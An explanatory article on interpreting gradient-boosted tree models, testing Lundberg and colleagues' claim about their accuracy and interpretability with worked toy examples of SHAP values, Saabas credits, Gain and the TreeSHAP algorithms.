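# Explaining boosted trees from local to global, and the claim that they beat neural networks on accuracy and linear models on interpretability

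## What the claim says, and the terms it needs

Gradient-boosted trees are machine learning models that predict by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees, often hundreds or thousands. They are a standard tool for tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns where each column (a feature) has a meaning of its own, such as age or blood pressure. A pixel in a photograph, by contrast, means almost nothing apart from its neighbours. Boosted trees tend to predict well from tables, but nobody can read a thousand trees and work out why the model rated one patient as high risk.

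In May 2019 Scott Lundberg, Su-In Lee and colleagues, most of them at the University of Washington, posted *Explainable AI for Trees*, a preprint presenting a method for explaining the predictions of tree-based models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the revised version in January 2020 as *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*. The method computes exactly and quickly how much each feature contributed to a single prediction, then combines many of these explanations to describe the whole model.

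### The wording

In a figure caption in the preprint, Lundberg and colleagues also wrote that gradient-boosted tree models "can be more accurate than neural networks and more interpretable ...". Two section headings make the accuracy and interpretability claims separately, each with the words "can be". The abstract of the journal version omits the comparison and lists the method's contributions: the algorithm, a measure of interactions between features, and tools for understanding the model globally. Between versions, the team also changed its description of tree models from "the most popular" non-linear models in use to "popular" ones.

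Read strictly, the claim that boosted trees "can" beat neural networks on accuracy is true if they do so on one dataset, and it implies nothing about the next. The stronger claim that boosted trees usually win needs evidence from many tabular datasets. Whether that holds also depends on the date, because pretrained neural networks overtook boosted trees in 2025 and 2026.

Lundberg and colleagues compare boosted trees with the strong rival on each count, neural networks on accuracy and linear models on interpretability. Few people would dispute the reverse pairing, that boosted trees are often more accurate than linear models and no harder to follow than neural networks. Anyone can check the accuracy half of the claim by holding back some rows of data and counting errors. The interpretability half depends on what "interpretable" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

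### The models, on one small table

Take four invented patients:

| Patient | Age | Blood pressure | Days in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 120 | 2 |
| B | 50 | 160 | 4 |
| C | 70 | 125 | 8 |
| D | 75 | 165 | 10 |

A decision tree sorts rows by yes-or-no questions about the columns. For each row in a final group, or leaf, it predicts the average outcome of the training rows in that leaf. The usual algorithm tries every column and cut point, keeps the question that leaves the smallest sum of squared errors, and repeats the search inside each group. Here the best first question is whether the patient is under 60. The two younger patients average 3 days and the two older ones average 9, and the squared errors add up to 4. A cut on blood pressure at 140 would leave 36.

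Single trees can stay small on real data too. The lecture slides *Tree-based Methods* give an example with 13 predictors for 303 patients with chest pain, where the tree that predicts heart disease best in cross-validation has six leaves. The slides describe trees as even easier to explain than linear regression but generally less accurate than other methods.

A random forest improves on the accuracy of a single tree by growing many trees and averaging their predictions. Each tree is grown on a random resample of the rows, and each split may use only a random subset of the columns (about 4 of the 13 in the heart data). The trees therefore make different mistakes, some of which cancel in the average.

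Boosting grows its trees in sequence. Suppose the first tree for the four patients has only the question about age, so that it predicts 3, 3, 9 and 9 days. The errors it leaves, called residuals, are −1, +1, −1 and +1. The second tree has these residuals as its target, and its best question is whether blood pressure is under 140: it subtracts a day if so and adds a day if not. The sum of the two trees gives 2, 4, 8 and 10, which is exactly right. In practice the algorithm shrinks each tree by a small factor $\lambda$ (0.01 in one of the slides' examples) so that the model learns slowly from many trees:

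$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \lambda \hat f^{\,b}(x)$$

Here $\hat f^{\,b}$ is the tree grown at step $b$. The "gradient" in the name comes from Friedman's *Greedy function approximation* (2001), which extended the procedure to other measures of error, including one for predicting categories. In this extended version, each new tree fits the direction in which changing the predictions would reduce the error fastest. With squared error, that direction is the residual.

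Linear regression multiplies each column by a coefficient and adds up the results. On the four patients, it assigns about 0.24 days to each year of age and 0.02 days to each point of blood pressure, and it also reproduces all four outcomes exactly. A lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which pushes the weak ones to zero and shortens the equation. For yes-or-no outcomes, logistic regression converts the same kind of weighted sum into a probability.

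The boosted trees and the linear equation make the same predictions for every patient in the table, but they can differ for other patients. For a 90-year-old with a blood pressure of 120, the boosted trees predict 8 days and the linear equation predicts 12.6. The trees' predictions change in steps and stay constant beyond the last cut, while the linear prediction keeps rising. The table's four rows are not enough to determine which prediction is right.

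A plain neural network stacks layers of simple units. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of all the columns and applies a nonlinear function to it, such as replacing negative values with zero. The next layer takes weighted sums of the results. With 13 columns and a single layer of 100 units, the network has about 1,500 adjustable numbers, and hardly any of them can be interpreted on their own.

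### Local and global explanation

Both models predict 10 days for patient D, and the average over the table is 6. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, here by dividing the extra 4 days among the features. In the boosted model, age adds 3 days and blood pressure adds 1. In the linear model, age adds about 3.5 and blood pressure about 0.5. So the local explanations differ even though the predictions are the same.

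A global explanation describes how a model behaves over a whole dataset. In a medical example from *Explainable AI needs formalization*, a global method gives a predictor such as age one constant importance score, while a local method gives it a separate score for each patient. For the boosted model above, a global explanation could be that age moves predictions by 3 days and blood pressure by 1. This is easy to state because each feature's effect is the same size for all four patients. In a real model the sizes vary, and a feature that hardly matters for most people can matter a great deal for a few.

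### Three meanings of "interpretable"

"Interpretable" sometimes means that a person can read the whole model. A linear equation with few terms is readable in this sense, but a typical boosted model is not. *Decision trees compensate for model misspecification* (2023) gives the example of 100 trees of depth 3 from the popular library XGBoost, which can have as many as 800 leaves. Readability seems to depend on size. In a user study, 1,000 participants ran a model by hand on a given input or worked out its prediction after a small change to the input, and their accuracy fell as the number of arithmetic operations rose. By the same logic, a linear model with 500 columns is not readable either. Still, if interpretable means readable, the claim about trees is false for any boosted model of ordinary size.

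Another meaning is that a person can explain one prediction. Lundberg had this in mind in *Seeing the forest for the trees*, the Allen School's announcement of the 2020 paper, where he said a model is interpretable when "we can understand how a model combined and weighted the various input features" to reach a given result. A good explanation method could bring boosted trees up to this standard. It is harder to see how it could make them more interpretable than linear models, which need no separate explanation method. In a linear model, each feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average.

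People also call a model interpretable when it relies on the true causes of the outcome, so that studying the model teaches them something about the world. Trees might be more interpretable than linear models in this sense. A linear model fitted to a curved relationship may compensate by putting weight on columns that have nothing to do with the outcome, which makes its coefficients easy to read but misleading. Lundberg and colleagues supported the interpretability half of the claim with an experiment on simulated outcomes that tests something close to this.

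Requiring an interpretable model to identify causes is a demanding standard, and not everyone accepts it. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of models that predict whether a person will commit another crime. Past crimes help predict future ones without causing them, and a short model that uses them can still be interpretable.

### The belief that accuracy has a price

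The claim drew attention because it contradicted an old belief that greater accuracy means less interpretability. The best-known statement of that belief is in "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (Breiman, 2001). Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who helped develop both decision trees and random forests, wrote that in prediction accuracy and simplicity "are in conflict". He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

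Breiman supported the prediction grades by comparing the error of a single tree with that of a forest on ten datasets. The forest had the lower error on all ten, though the margin varied widely. The error fell from 17.1% to 6.2% on handwritten ZIP Code digits, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes dataset.

But Breiman advised analysts to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model works, rather than settle for simple models. He argued that the goal is accurate information and that readability is only one way to get it. His main example was a table of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 variables, on which logistic regression had an error rate of 17.4% and a random forest 12.3%. The regression coefficients singled out variables 7 and 11, but a regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9%. The forest singled out variables 12 and 17, and a forest using either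 one alone had an error rate of 14.3%. So the model that doctors could read had singled out the wrong variables. This 2001 argument is nearly the same as the interpretability half of the 2019 claim, but the example is one small dataset, where the two models' errors differ by about eight patients.

In the same year, Friedman was already describing boosted trees as "interpretable" and supplying tools to interpret them, but the belief in a trade-off persisted. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the explanation framework behind the later tree method, opened by describing "a tension between accuracy and interpretability", in which the most accurate models for large datasets were often ones that even experts struggled to interpret.

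Few studies have measured how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model. Johansson and colleagues compared ensembles of trees with transparent models on 16 drug-research tasks. According to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), the best ensemble beat the main transparent model by less than 5% in accuracy on average. Rudin argues that the trade-off mostly vanishes when outcomes are noisy, as they are in much of medicine and criminal justice. She says Breiman saw a conflict because the simple models available to him were linear equations and trees that 1980s computers could not optimise. As of April 2026, *Improving Explanations* (2026) still called the trade-off's existence "contentious".

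### Shapley values

In the four-patient example it was easy to divide the credit, because each model added a term for age to a term for blood pressure. Most models combine features in more complicated ways. If high blood pressure lengthened the stay only for patients over 60, the extra days would depend on both features, and we would need a rule for splitting them between the two.

Lundberg and colleagues took their rule from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings. Suppose Ana and Ben run a market stall. Ana would earn 40 alone, Ben would earn 20 alone, and together they earn 100. If Ana arrives first, she brings in 40 and Ben then adds 60. If Ben arrives first, he brings in 20 and Ana then adds 80. A player's Shapley value is their average contribution over all orders of arrival, so Ana gets (40 + 80)/2 = 60 and Ben gets (60 + 20)/2 = 40.

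For a set $N$ of $M$ players, with $v(S)$ standing for what a group $S$ earns without the others, the value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is what $i$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the players in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. With two players, it is always one half.

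SHAP explains a prediction by treating the features as the players and the model's output as the earnings. The value function $v$ is the rule for what the model outputs when only some features are known. A SHAP value is a feature's Shapley value for one prediction, under a stated value function.

Lundberg and Lee built on earlier results in game theory to show that only one way of dividing the credit has three properties together:

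- Local accuracy. The feature values plus a baseline add up to the prediction. For patient D in the boosted model, 6 + 3 + 1 = 10.
- Missingness. A feature that is absent from the input gets no credit. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) uses the name for a slightly broader condition, under which a feature gets zero if adding it never changes the expected prediction.
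- Consistency. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its credit must not fall.

Even sensible-looking rules can violate consistency. Suppose Ana and Ben divide the 100 in proportion to what each earns alone, so Ana gets about 67. If Ben improves so that he earns 30 alone and the pair earns 110, Ana still adds 40 if she arrives first and 80 if she arrives second, but her proportional share drops to about 63. Her Shapley value stays at 60, and Ben's rises to 50.

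The formula takes a lot of computation. With 13 features there are 4,096 groups to evaluate for each feature, and the number doubles with every feature added. The uniqueness result also holds only once the value function is fixed, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains. The theorem does not determine what a model "outputs" for a patient whose age is known but whose blood pressure is not. An analyst could fill in the blood pressure with values from the whole table or only from patients of a similar age, and the two choices can give different SHAP values for the same prediction.

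## Before 2018: importance scores for tree ensembles and their inconsistency

Analysts explained tree models for more than thirty years without Shapley values. Most of their tools were global and gave each feature a single score or curve. Methods that credit features for a single prediction came much later. Lundberg and colleagues argued for SHAP values partly by showing how these older tools fail on two trees small enough to check by hand.

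### Scores for the whole model

The simplest score, the split count, is the number of times the trees split on a feature. Every split counts equally. The boosted model for the four hospital patients splits once on age and once on blood pressure, so the two features tie, although age changes predictions by 3 days and blood pressure by only 1.

Gain takes the size of the effect into account. Every split reduces the model's error on the training data, and Gain credits the reduction to the feature in the question. For the hospital patients, the question about age cuts the sum of squared errors from 40 to 4 and the question about blood pressure removes the rest, so age gets 36 and blood pressure gets 4. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, trace the idea to work by Breiman and colleagues in 1984. For a single tree, the Gain of feature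 $i$ is

$$\text{Gain}_i = \sum_{t \,:\, \text{split on } i} p(t)\,\Delta(t)$$

The sum runs over the tree's questions about feature $i$. The share of training rows that reach question $t$ is $p(t)$, and $\Delta(t)$ is the drop in average error that the question brings among those rows. The popular packages XGBoost, scikit-learn and gbm used scores of this kind by default, according to *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). The name of XGBoost's "gain" option can be misleading, though, because the option reports the average per split rather than the total, according to the documentation of Alibi, a software library for explaining models.

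Permutation importance needs only the model's predictions. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the rows, which breaks their link to the outcome, and measures how much the error rises. Shuffling age for the four hospital patients raises the mean squared error from 0 to 18 on average, and shuffling blood pressure raises it to 2. In random forests, both permutation importance and Gain tend to favour continuous features and features with many categories, according to earlier research cited in *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (Palczewska et al., 2013).

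A partial dependence plot gives a curve instead of a score. To draw one for blood pressure, the analyst sets blood pressure to 120 in every row, averages the predictions, then repeats for 130, 140 and so on. The averaging can hide interactions. If high blood pressure raises the risk a lot for young people and only a little for old people, the plot shows an increase somewhere in between. *Explainable AI for Trees* gives a real example, a mortality model in which the effect of a given blood pressure depends on age, but the partial dependence plot doesn't show this. *Forest Floor Visualizations of Random Forests* (2016) proposed splitting each prediction into feature contributions and plotting those, so that the interactions stay visible.

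### Explaining one prediction

For one small tree, the obvious way to explain a patient's prediction is to list the questions that the patient's row passed through and their answers, known as the decision path. But the boosted mortality model in *Explainable AI for Trees* had 6,765 trees with up to four questions each, so one patient's list could contain about 27,000 answers. The list also doesn't show how much each answer mattered.

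In 2014 Ando Saabas published a way of condensing the path in a blog post, *Why model interpretation?*. His example was an analyst at a credit card company who wants to know why a random forest flagged a transaction as fraud. Every point in a tree, not just every leaf, has an average outcome: the mean over the training rows that reach it. As a row moves down the tree, this average changes at each question, and the Saabas method credits the change to the feature in the question. With $\bar f(t)$ as the average at question $t$ and $t'$ as the next point on the path, the credit to feature $i$ is

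$$\phi^{\text{Saabas}}_i = \sum_{t \text{ on path},\ \text{split on } i} \bigl[\bar f(t') - \bar f(t)\bigr]$$

The credits and the average at the root add up to the tree's prediction. The analyst averages the credits over the trees in a forest and sums them over the trees in a boosted model. For patient D in the hospital example, the credits equal the SHAP values, because the two features do not interact in that model.

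Saabas argued that this gave random forests "a similar level of interpretability as linear models", since every prediction became a sum of contributions. His argument is close to the interpretability half of the claim that Lundberg and colleagues made five years later, and they too used "interpretable" to mean that one prediction can be explained.

Palczewska and colleagues had posted the same procedure in December 2013, so it is not quite fair of Lundberg and colleagues to call the method an unpublished heuristic. Palczewska and colleagues credited the procedure to earlier work by Kuz'min and colleagues on models that predict numbers, and extended it to models that predict categories. In one of their examples, a forest of two trees classifies ten iris flowers by species. For one flower, the probability of the species virginica starts at 0.5, sepal width adds 0.125 and petal length subtracts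 0.625, leaving zero. Saabas wrote under his post that he had found the method independently and learned of a paper on it later. By 2017 the method was built into XGBoost as its way of explaining single predictions.

### Cough and Fever

Lundberg and Lee tested these methods on two trees that give a patient a risk score based on fever and cough. Equal numbers of patients have neither symptom, only a fever, only a cough, or both.

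| | Neither | Fever only | Cough only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

Model B is Model A with 10 points added whenever the patient has a cough, so Cough matters more in B. Model A splits on Fever first and then on Cough. Model B splits on Cough first, because that split now reduces the error most, and then on Fever.

In Model A, the average prediction is 20 over all patients, 40 among those with a fever, and 80 among those who also have a cough. For a patient with both symptoms, the Saabas method therefore credits 20 to Fever and 40 to Cough. In Model B, the average starts at 25, rises to 50 among patients with a cough, and reaches 90 among those who also have a fever, so Cough gets 25 and Fever gets 40. Model B depends more on Cough than Model A does, yet Cough's credit falls from 40 to 25.

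Gain has the same problem. Model A's outputs have a variance of 1,200. The question about Fever removes 400 of it and the questions about Cough remove the other 800. In Model B the variance is 1,425, of which Cough removes 625 and Fever removes 800. Cough's Gain drops from 800 to 625.

Shapley values average a feature's contribution over both orders. In Model B, Cough adds 25 if it comes first. If Fever comes first, the average prediction among patients with a fever is 45, and Cough then adds 45. The mean of 25 and 45 is 35. The same calculation for Model A gives 30, so Cough gets more credit in Model B, as it should. The table gives all the scores, with permutation importance measured as the average rise in mean squared error over all shuffles.

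| Score | A: Fever | A: Cough | B: Fever | B: Cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas, patient with both | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| SHAP, patient with both | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

In Model B, only permutation importance and the two SHAP scores rank Cough above Fever. Saabas, Gain and the split count wrongly put Fever ahead, so they can mislead analysts who look at only one model as well as those who compare scores between two versions.

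Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to explain Model A. The participants saw the tree, learned that a patient's risk had risen from 20 to 80, and divided the 60 points between the two symptoms. Their answers were closer to the SHAP values than to the Saabas credits. This is weak evidence about real models, since people naturally give equal shares to two symptoms that play identical roles.

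### One ordering instead of all of them

The problem is that Saabas credits are contributions in the sense of the Shapley formula for only one ordering of the features, the order in which the tree splits on them. In Model A, Fever and Cough are equally good choices for the first split. If the tree split on Cough first, it would make exactly the same predictions, but Cough would get 20 and Fever 40. The credit therefore depends on the tree's structure as well as its output.

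The Saabas method and gain usually give too little credit to features near the root of a tree. Suppose a tree outputs 32 for patients who have all five of certain symptoms and 0 for everyone else, and each symptom is present in half the patients independently of the others. The average output is 1. For a patient with all five symptoms, the average doubles at every question, from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and finally 32. The Saabas method therefore credits 1 to the symptom at the root and 16 to the last one, although all five play identical roles and each has a Shapley value of 6.2. Gain divides the credit the same way, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. *Explainable AI for Trees* reports this bias for such multi-way AND functions and calls it particularly troubling, because the algorithm that grows the tree puts the most useful questions first, so features near the root are likely to be the most important.

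A starker case is exclusive or, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two features is present. Knowing one feature does not change the average output, so the feature at the root gets no credit and the other gets all of it. Saabas (2016), in *Random forest interpretation*, used this example to concede that a plain sum of contributions cannot capture interactions. Shapley values would divide the credit equally but would not reveal the interaction either.

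Saabas credits depend on the order in which a tree uses the features, so averaging over many trees with different orders should fix the problem. *Explainable AI for Trees* proves that it does in an extreme case, where every feature is binary and an infinite number of trees each choose their questions at random until they have used every feature. Each path is then a random ordering of the features, and all orderings occur equally often, so the average of the Saabas credits equals the SHAP value. In the Cough and Fever example, half the random trees for Model B would credit 25 to Cough and the other half 45, which averages to 35.

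Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result for Gain in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*. With infinite data and infinitely many random trees on categorical features, Gain is also a Shapley value, for a game in which the value of a group of features is the information it carries about the outcome.

In practice, tree-building algorithms do not choose splits at random. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) describes a case with two nearly equally good features where the better one is always at the root, so the other ordering never occurs, however many trees there are. Boosted trees are also usually shallow, so many features never appear on a given path.

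The inconsistency is proven, but it may change few conclusions for a large forest. Sutera and colleagues compared Saabas credits with exact SHAP values on two classification problems, one of them images of handwritten digits, using forests of 1,000 trees. The average correlation between the sizes of the two sets of scores was close to 1. Those forests chose their cut points at random, so they come closer than boosted trees to meeting the theorem's conditions. Still, *Explainable AI for Trees* also found that Saabas credits approximate SHAP values better as the number of trees grows.

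Methods that follow the path have lasted partly because they need little computation. *Individualized and Global Feature Attributions for Gradient Boosted Trees* (2022) adapted the Saabas method to boosted trees trained with a penalty on large leaf values, and computing the credits takes no more work than making the prediction. *Local MDI+* (2025), a descendant of Gain, reports that it identifies the truly important features better than other local methods.

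### The cost of sampling

Before 2018, analysts could already estimate Shapley values for any model. Štrumbelj and Kononenko published a method in 2010, and Lundberg and Lee added another, Kernel SHAP, in 2017. These methods are model-agnostic, meaning that they only run the model on altered inputs and don't use its internal structure. The simplest version draws a random order of the features and starts from a reference row. It switches the features one by one to the patient's values, records how the output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over many orders.

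Such estimates are noisy, and halving the noise takes about four times as many runs. In tests on XGBoost models with 1,000 trees, Lundberg and colleagues also had to increase the number of runs in proportion to the number of features to keep the noise constant.

They estimated the running time for their kidney disease data, which has 10,745 hospital visits and 333 features. Keeping the standard deviation of an estimate below 1% of the effect of the tenth most important feature took about 100,000 runs of the model per explanation. At that rate, explaining the dataset would take 1.8 days on one processor. SHAP interaction values, which credit pairs of features, would take 3.3 years. That is roughly 2 × 333 times as long, because the interactions require explaining each prediction twice per feature, once with the feature fixed as present and once as absent.

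Both figures are lower bounds because they count only the time spent running the model and assume a single reference row. But 1.8 processor-days takes about an hour on a machine with 48 cores, which is hard to call "intractable", the word used in *Explainable AI for Trees*. The 1% noise limit is also strict. A 10% limit would require about a hundredth of the runs, or 26 minutes of processor time for the basic values and 12 days for the interactions.

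Sampling is even less practical for larger tables. The team's hospital data has 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features. If each run of the model took as long as in the kidney example, basic values at the strict limit would take more than five months on one processor, and interactions would take nearly 2,000 years.

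## From 2018: exact Shapley values for trees

Sampling ignores the structure of the model, but a decision tree already stores almost everything the Shapley formula needs. In 2018 Lundberg and colleagues published Tree SHAP, an algorithm that uses this information to compute the Shapley values of a tree ensemble exactly, in a time that barely depends on the number of features. *Explainable AI for Trees* later added a variant that explains a prediction by comparing it with a set of reference rows, called a background dataset. The original is now usually called path-dependent TreeSHAP, and the variant interventional TreeSHAP.

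### The slow version

Path-dependent TreeSHAP computes its value function by walking down the tree from the root. At each split, if the feature is known, it takes the branch that matches the patient's value. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by the number of training rows each branch received. The tree keeps these counts from training, so the method needs no extra data.

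Take Model B, the risk score that is 10 for patients with only a cough, 90 for patients with a cough and a fever, and 0 for everyone else. Its tree splits on Cough first, and each of the four groups has a quarter of the training rows. For a patient with both symptoms, the rule gives these outputs:

| Known features | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0 + 0 + 10 + 90) / 4 | 25 |
| Cough | (10 + 90) / 2 | 50 |
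| Fever | (0 + 90) / 2 | 45 |
| Both | 90 | 90 |

Averaging over the two orders gives the SHAP values already worked out for this patient, 35 for Cough and 30 for Fever.

The computation is slow because there are so many subsets. Each walk can visit all $L$ leaves of a tree, and the program has to repeat it for $T$ trees, $M$ features and up to $2^M$ subsets. The running time is therefore $O(TLM2^M)$, meaning that it grows in proportion to $TLM2^M$. (The 2018 paper left out the factor $M$, which is reasonable if the program stores each subset's output and reuses it for every feature.) For 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, this comes to about $10^{38}$ steps.

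### The fast version

A tree is a sum of rules, one for each leaf. The leaf worth 90 in Model B is the rule "if the patient has a cough and a fever, add 90". Every patient satisfies exactly one rule, so adding up all the rules gives the tree's output. The Shapley formula only adds outputs and multiplies them by constants, so a feature's SHAP value for the tree is the sum of its SHAP values for the rules. The same holds for a sum of trees, so the algorithm can compute SHAP values for each leaf of each tree separately and add them up.

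Treating leaves separately helps because each leaf's rule uses few features. A feature the rule does not use gets no credit from it, and dropping that feature does not change the other features' credit. The hospital model in *Explainable AI for Trees* has 2,185 features, but its trees are at most 10 questions deep, so each leaf is a game with at most 10 players.

Ten players still form 1,024 subsets, and the algorithm avoids listing them too. For each feature $j$ on the path to a leaf it needs only two numbers. The number $o_j$ applies when the feature is known: it is 1 if the patient's value stays on the path and 0 if it leaves. The number $z_j$ applies when the feature is unknown, and it is the share of training rows that stay on the path at that question. If the leaf's output is $c$ and the known features are $S$, the leaf contributes

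$$c \prod_{j \in S} o_j \prod_{j \notin S} z_j$$

Because this is a product with one factor per feature, the algorithm can process many subsets together. It keeps a separate running total for each subset size because the Shapley formula gives different weights to subsets of different sizes.

A step called EXTEND updates the totals each time the path reaches a new feature. Every existing subset either leaves the feature out, in which case its share is multiplied by $z_j$ and its size stays the same, or takes it in, in which case its share is multiplied by $o_j$ and its size grows by one. At the leaf, a step called UNWIND reverses EXTEND for one feature $i$ at a time, which leaves the totals for all the other features on the path. Let $W_i$ be the sum of these totals, with the Shapley weights included. The credit that feature $i$ gets from the leaf is

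$$\phi_i^{\text{leaf}} = c\,(o_i - z_i)\,W_i$$

The order of the EXTEND steps does not affect the totals, so UNWIND can remove a feature from anywhere on the path. This also lets the algorithm handle trees that split on a feature twice along one path, for example on whether age is under 60 and then on whether it is under 45. UNWIND removes the earlier entry for age, and EXTEND adds a single entry that combines both conditions.

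Model B is small enough to check by hand. For the leaf worth 90, both symptoms have $o = 1$ and $z = \tfrac12$. Removing Cough to find its credit leaves only Fever. Fever is either unknown, with a share of ½, or known, with a share of 1, and each case has a Shapley weight of ½. So $W$ is ¾, and Cough gets 90 × ½ × ¾ = 33.75 from this leaf, as does Fever.

The leaf with value 10 requires a cough and no fever. The patient has a fever, so Fever has $o = 0$. For Cough, $W$ is ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = ¼, and the credit is 10 × ½ × ¼ = 1.25. For Fever, $W$ is ¾ and the credit is 10 × (0 − ½) × ¾ = −3.75, which is negative because learning that the patient has a fever rules this leaf out.

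| Leaf | Cough | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Cough and fever, worth 90 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| Cough only, worth 10 | 1.25 | −3.75 |
| The two leaves worth 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 30 |

These values match the slow version's. The fast version saves no work with only two features, but the saving grows with depth. In the earlier example, where an output of 32 requires all five symptoms, each symptom has 16 subsets of the other four, and the algorithm merges them into five totals. Their weighted sum is 0.3875, so each symptom gets 32 × ½ × 0.3875 = 6.2, however deep in the tree it is.

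Each EXTEND or UNWIND takes at most about $D$ steps, where $D$ is the depth of the tree. A leaf may need one UNWIND for each of $D$ features, so each leaf takes up to about $D^2$ steps and the total is $O(TLD^2)$, which doesn't depend on the number of features. For 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, this is about $10^8$ steps instead of $10^{38}$. Lundberg and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction of an XGBoost model of that size took 0.08 seconds.

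By a rough count, TreeSHAP also needs far fewer steps than sampling. The kidney disease model has 2,300 trees, each up to five questions deep, so TreeSHAP needs at most about 1.8 million steps per explanation. Low-noise sampling needed 100,000 runs of the model, which take up to 1.15 billion steps.

Lundberg's team checked the algorithm against the slow version on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features. The code became part of XGBoost and of LightGBM, another popular library for boosted trees. The Shapley values are exact for the value function that averages by training counts, but whether that is the right value function is disputed.

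### A background dataset, and explaining the loss

Interventional TreeSHAP uses a different value function, which fills in unknown features with the values from one background row at a time. The resulting row, part patient and part background, reaches a single leaf, so the algorithm doesn't need to average branches. It then averages the credits over all the background rows.

*Explainable AI for Trees* gave the algorithm without a mathematical proof. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, supplied one, and it also shows why the calculation is so cheap. Consider the path to one leaf, with output $c$. Suppose that for $a$ features the patient's value stays on the path and the background row's value leaves it, and that for $b$ features it is the other way round. A hybrid row reaches the leaf only if it takes all $a$ features from the patient and all $b$ features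 from the background row. So the leaf gives

$$+c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!} \;\text{ to each of the } a \text{ features,} \qquad -c\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!} \;\text{ to each of the } b \text{ features}$$

The positive fraction is the share of all orderings in which the feature arrives last of the $a$ and before any of the $b$, which opens the path to the leaf. The negative fraction is the share in which it arrives first of the $b$ and after all of the $a$, which closes the path. If both rows fail the same split on the path, the leaf contributes nothing.

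In Model B, we compare the patient who has both symptoms with a background row that has neither. The leaf worth 90 has $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, so it contributes 45 to each symptom. The leaf worth 10 has $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, so it contributes 5 to Cough and −5 to Fever. The totals are 50 for Cough and 40 for Fever, which add up to 90, the difference between the patient's prediction of 90 and the background row's prediction of 0.

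If the background row has only a fever, Cough gets the whole difference of 90. If it has only a cough, Fever gets the whole difference of 80. If it has both symptoms, there is no difference to divide. The averages over the four kinds of row are 35 for Cough and 30 for Fever. These match the path-dependent values because fever and cough are independent in the training data. The two methods can disagree when features are correlated.

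The program can do each comparison in one walk through the tree by following both rows at once and splitting the walk only where they take different branches. It then passes the partial credits back up the tree instead of looping over features at each leaf. The running time is $O(TRL)$ for $R$ background rows. Lundberg's team used 200 rows, so the interventional bound is over 12 times the path-dependent bound for trees of depth 4 and twice that bound for trees of depth 10.

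The variant's main purpose was to explain a model's loss, a measure of how wrong each prediction is. Developers can use these explanations to find which features make predictions worse. Path-dependent TreeSHAP cannot provide them because it averages outputs inside each tree, and the loss is not a simple sum over trees. Suppose the true answer is 5 and the model would output 0 for one background row and 10 for another. The average output is 5, which has no error, but the average squared error is 25. To get the average loss right, the algorithm needs the model's actual output for each hybrid row, so it has to handle the background rows one by one.

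Even so, the loss explanations are approximate. For each background row, the algorithm computes exact credits for the difference in the model's output. It then converts them to credits for the difference in loss with Deep SHAP, an approximation from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper that scales the credits in proportion. Similarly, the trees of a boosted classifier usually add up to log-odds, and path-dependent TreeSHAP is exact for that sum but not for the probability that users see.

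### Credit for pairs of features

SHAP values do not show how much of a feature's credit comes from working together with another feature. Lundberg and colleagues proposed SHAP interaction values for this purpose, based on the Shapley interaction index from game theory. For features $i$ and $j$, with $v$ again as the value function, the value is

$$\Phi_{i,j} = \frac12 \sum_{S} w_s\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) + v(S) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\})\bigr], \qquad w_s = \frac{s!\,(M-2-s)!}{(M-1)!}$$

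The sum runs over every group $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, and $s$ is the number of features in the group. The bracket measures how much more (or less) the two features add together than they add separately. The factor ½ splits the interaction equally between two cells of a table, $\Phi_{i,j}$ and $\Phi_{j,i}$. Each feature's main effect is the part of its SHAP value that is left after subtracting its interactions:

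$$\Phi_{i,i} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \Phi_{i,j}$$

For Model B, the bracket is 90 + 25 − 50 − 45 = 20, so each of the two interaction cells gets 10. The main effects are 35 − 10 = 25 for Cough and 30 − 10 = 20 for Fever. The four cells add up to 65, the difference between this patient's output of 90 and the average output of 25.

Saabas used exclusive or to show the limits of a plain sum of contributions. For a row with an output of 1, against an average of ½, each feature has a SHAP value of ¼, which looks like an ordinary contribution. The interaction values are ¼ in each of the two shared cells and zero for both main effects, so the whole difference from the average comes from the interaction.

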